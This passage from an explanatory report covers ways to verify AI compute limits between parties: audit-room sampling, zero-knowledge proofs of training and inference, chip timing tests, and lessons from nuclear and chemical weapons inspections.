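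The verifier's computers could also send one bit at a time by deliberately disagreeing with the others. Cankaya proposes a limit on such faults, but it would have to be very strict because the pattern of faults can carry a message, as with rare alarms from an on-chip classifier. Up to two faults in 1,000 audits could convey almost 19 bits, enough to encode a model's width and depth. Reporting only the number of faults would cut this to 1.6 bits.

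Reproducing a computation exactly in the audit room requires knowing the chip type, the number format, the software versions, the batch size and how the operator divided the model. An outsider with telemetry usually lacks these facts, so the list is almost as sensitive as the code.

The verifier does not need to check much. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

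1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. But in a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that each perform 400 trillion operations a second, 0.1% of the computing over 90 days is about 6 × 10²³ operations. That is far below a limit of 10²⁶, but enough to train a smaller model.

Nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya calls the paper a draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also propose a data centre that both sides have verified, and think a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. Cankaya's room keeps even encrypted records on the operator's site, but every site then needs its own room, guarded with extreme care. A shared data centre needs only one, but the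 most sensitive records have to travel to it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend wants to prove that their colours differ. He hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ but has not learned what they are.

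For a computation, the statement has the form "I know a secret *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*". Here *x* is a public input, *y* is the public result and *C* is a calculation that both sides know. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list the properties such a proof needs:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can always convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of success.
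- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing about *w* beyond the truth of the statement.

In most systems for neural networks, *w* contains the weights and *C* contains the architecture. The verifier has to know *C* to check the proof, so the architecture is public. Liang and colleagues assume this, as does *TeleSparse* (2025), which notes that earlier work did the same. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training also reveal the training method, because the method is part of the calculation the verifier checks. A developer that used a standard proof to avoid sending telemetry would therefore reveal the information it wanted to protect.

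Some newer systems hide the architecture as well. Cankaya cites one for convolutional networks, by Guo, Qu, Guo and Zhang, in which the prover commits to the architecture and the verifier learns only the model's approximate scale. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that hiding the architecture usually makes proofs more complex and rules out some shortcuts that depend on knowing it.

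In principle, a developer could prove that a training run stayed under a computing limit without revealing the model's size. It would commit to the number of weights *N* and the number of training tokens *D*, and then prove that the committed numbers satisfy

6 × *N* × *D* ≤ 10²⁶

A model with 400 billion weights trained on 8.6 trillion tokens would use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and pass. A model half the size trained on twice as much text would also pass, and the verifier could not tell the two apart. This proof would take very little computation, since it involves only two multiplications and a comparison.

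The difficulty is connecting *N* and *D* to what the chips did, because a developer could commit to a small model and train a large one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests having flexHEG processors attach signed receipts to intermediate results, recording how much computation each result took. A developer could then prove that the receipts for a finished model add up to less than the limit, without showing them. The verifier would have to trust the processors that signed the receipts. No published system appears to prove such a limit for a large language model while hiding its architecture.

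The alternative is to prove the training itself, which takes far more computation. The figures below come from Liang and colleagues and from Cankaya's review of earlier systems.

| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One forward pass | 81 million | About an hour on 128 processor cores |
| zkLLM | One forward pass on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one A100 |
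| zkLLMPoT | A test result on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds on one A100 |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving the 260,000 steps of a 90-day training run one after another would take more than seven years, even for a network of 10 million weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes ways to fold the proofs for all the steps into a single certificate, which makes checking easier, but someone still has to prove every step.

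Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving how well the finished model performs, not how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The time needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took. The proof can show that a model reaches a certain score, but not how much computing the developer used.

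The 131 seconds is a sum of separate timings for the model's main operations, some of which Liang and colleagues estimated from measurements at other sizes. Committing to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model takes about another half hour, but the developer has to do it only once. An A100 can run the 512-token forward pass in less than a tenth of a second, so the proof takes more than a thousand times as long.

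Some designs are meant for much larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework meant to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, with proofs that stay the same size however large the model is. Small proofs are quick to check, but generating them may still be slow. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the cost of proving inference for leading models is still orders of magnitude too high for commercial use, and none of the four vendors it reviewed offers such proofs.

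Proving only a random sample of requests takes much less computation. Cankaya calculates that 100 of a fleet's 200,000 GPUs could produce about 11,000 zkLLM proofs a day for a 13-billion-weight model. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5% of the fleet. That estimate assumes proving time keeps growing with the square root of model size, as it did for much smaller models.

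These proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips use decimals and round them slightly differently depending on the order of operations. A proof may therefore cover a close copy of the model rather than the exact calculation that produced the recorded answer. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of one 4-billion-weight model in ordinary software, but doing so inside a proof remains an unsolved problem.

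### Timing a chip's answers

A proof covers only the work the operator submits, so it cannot show that the operator's other chips were idle. Monfared and colleagues test for undeclared work by sending a chip random tasks and timing its responses, because a chip busy with something else takes longer. The test does not require trusting the chip's counters or software.

One kind of task is a hash puzzle, in which the chip tries random inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a set number. If the chip makes *R* attempts a second and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average time is 1/(*Rp*) seconds. Individual times vary widely by chance, and even an average over 20 puzzles is typically off by about 22%. Repeated squaring gives steadier times because each step needs the result of the previous one.

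A third task is to multiply two large matrices, *A* and *B*, which occupies the tensor cores. The verifier can check the answer *C* without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and tests whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, allowing for small rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, a wrong answer passes each test at most half the time, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests.

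In the fourth task, which tests memory, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a hash that the chip can calculate quickly only if the data are still there. When Monfared and colleagues moved the data to the host computer's memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A standard H100 has 80 GB, so a chip that keeps passing has only 20 GB left for a model, enough for at most 10 billion weights at two bytes each. The test therefore limits the size of the model on the chip as well as measuring memory use.

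The verifier receives only an answer and the time it took, not the developer's code, data or counters. But that time depends on the model. In the experiments, larger language models slowed the answers more. Different tasks also compete for different parts of the chip, so a verifier that combined them could build a rough profile of the job. The memory test could reveal more if the verifier could change the size of the data block. By repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, it could find the job's memory use to within 1 GB in seven tests. Fixing the block size in advance would prevent this.

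Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that timing can leak information about other jobs. They suggest padding, random delays or added noise, though a verifier who sent many tasks could average out the randomness.

The first three tasks run continuously, so they raise the chip's power draw throughout monitoring and slow the developer's own work. On an otherwise idle site with 10,000 chips of 700 watts each, they could draw up to 7 megawatts. The memory test runs about once a minute on average and uses very little extra power or computing time, but it takes up most of the chip's memory. A developer who needs that memory for a large model could not use the test during normal work, so it is better suited to chips that are supposed to be idle or switched to small jobs.

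A late answer does not show whether the competing job was training, inference or something unrelated to AI. Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold and did not measure how often the method would raise false alarms or miss hidden work. They acknowledge that an operator could have a spare chip of the same model answer for a busy one. To rule this out, the verifier would have to test all the chips at once or control the connections between them.

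### What arms inspectors have tried

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because they need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. They can check it for an agreed attribute, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium, or compare it with a template, which is a recording of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

Both methods normally need an information barrier, because the measurements are secret. Cankaya describes two examples, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET analyses radiation readings on simple hardware that both sides can inspect and shows only a pass or a fail. TRIS does a similar job with hardware built for one comparison.

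In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to compare warheads without recording their secret design. The owner first secretly loads each neutron detector with the count that a genuine warhead should bring up to an agreed total. The inspector then fires neutrons through the object at the detectors. If the agreed total is 1,000, and 300 neutrons should reach one detector and 800 another, the owner loads them with 700 and 200. A fake gives different totals. A genuine warhead brings both detectors to about 1,000, and because the total is the same everywhere, the inspector learns nothing about the design.

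The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the template and which on the object under test. If the sets differ, the owner has a 50% chance of getting caught each time, as in the test with the coloured balls. The loaded counts vary randomly in the same way as real neutron counts, so the noise reveals nothing.

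Monitors of AI chips can use either approach. Checking a limit on training computation uses an attribute, while Kimpson's comparison of live current with recordings of declared jobs uses a template. In both fields, an attribute check needs no reference object, but both sides have to agree on a property they are willing to disclose. A template can stay secret, but inspectors need to know that it is genuine. Inspectors could pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile, but a new AI model has no such trusted example, so someone has to supervise the recording of its template.

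Glaser, Barak and Goldston's method would be hard to apply to a power trace because a chip's current changes with the batch size, the users' requests and the temperature, whereas a warhead stays the same and inspectors can measure it again. If an operator loaded a sensor with the complement of the expected trace, the total would rarely be flat, and the remaining variation could reveal something about the model.

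Computation has one great advantage over warheads, though, because an operator can copy it exactly, re-run it elsewhere, and use a hash to show that the copy is faithful. But inspectors might examine a few thousand warheads over many years, while Cankaya expects an AI system to screen millions of computations a day, which rules out most manual checks.

Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The audit room therefore uses separate computers for each side and compares their answers.

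The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a model for in-person inspections. A member state can request an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, and the host can use "managed access" to protect unrelated secrets. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings instead of seeing them all, and may limit chemical analysis to checking for listed substances. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules are largely untested in real disputes.

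Managed access would work well for counting chips, checking seals and tracing cables in a data centre, because inspectors can do this with the screens off. But covering a server does not necessarily stop its radio emissions. Xiao and colleagues used a backpack-sized receiver to pick up emissions from single consumer GPUs several metres away. A developer would have to search the inspectors' equipment or pause sensitive jobs during the visit. If it paused them, the inspectors would learn how many chips the site had but not what the chips normally ran.
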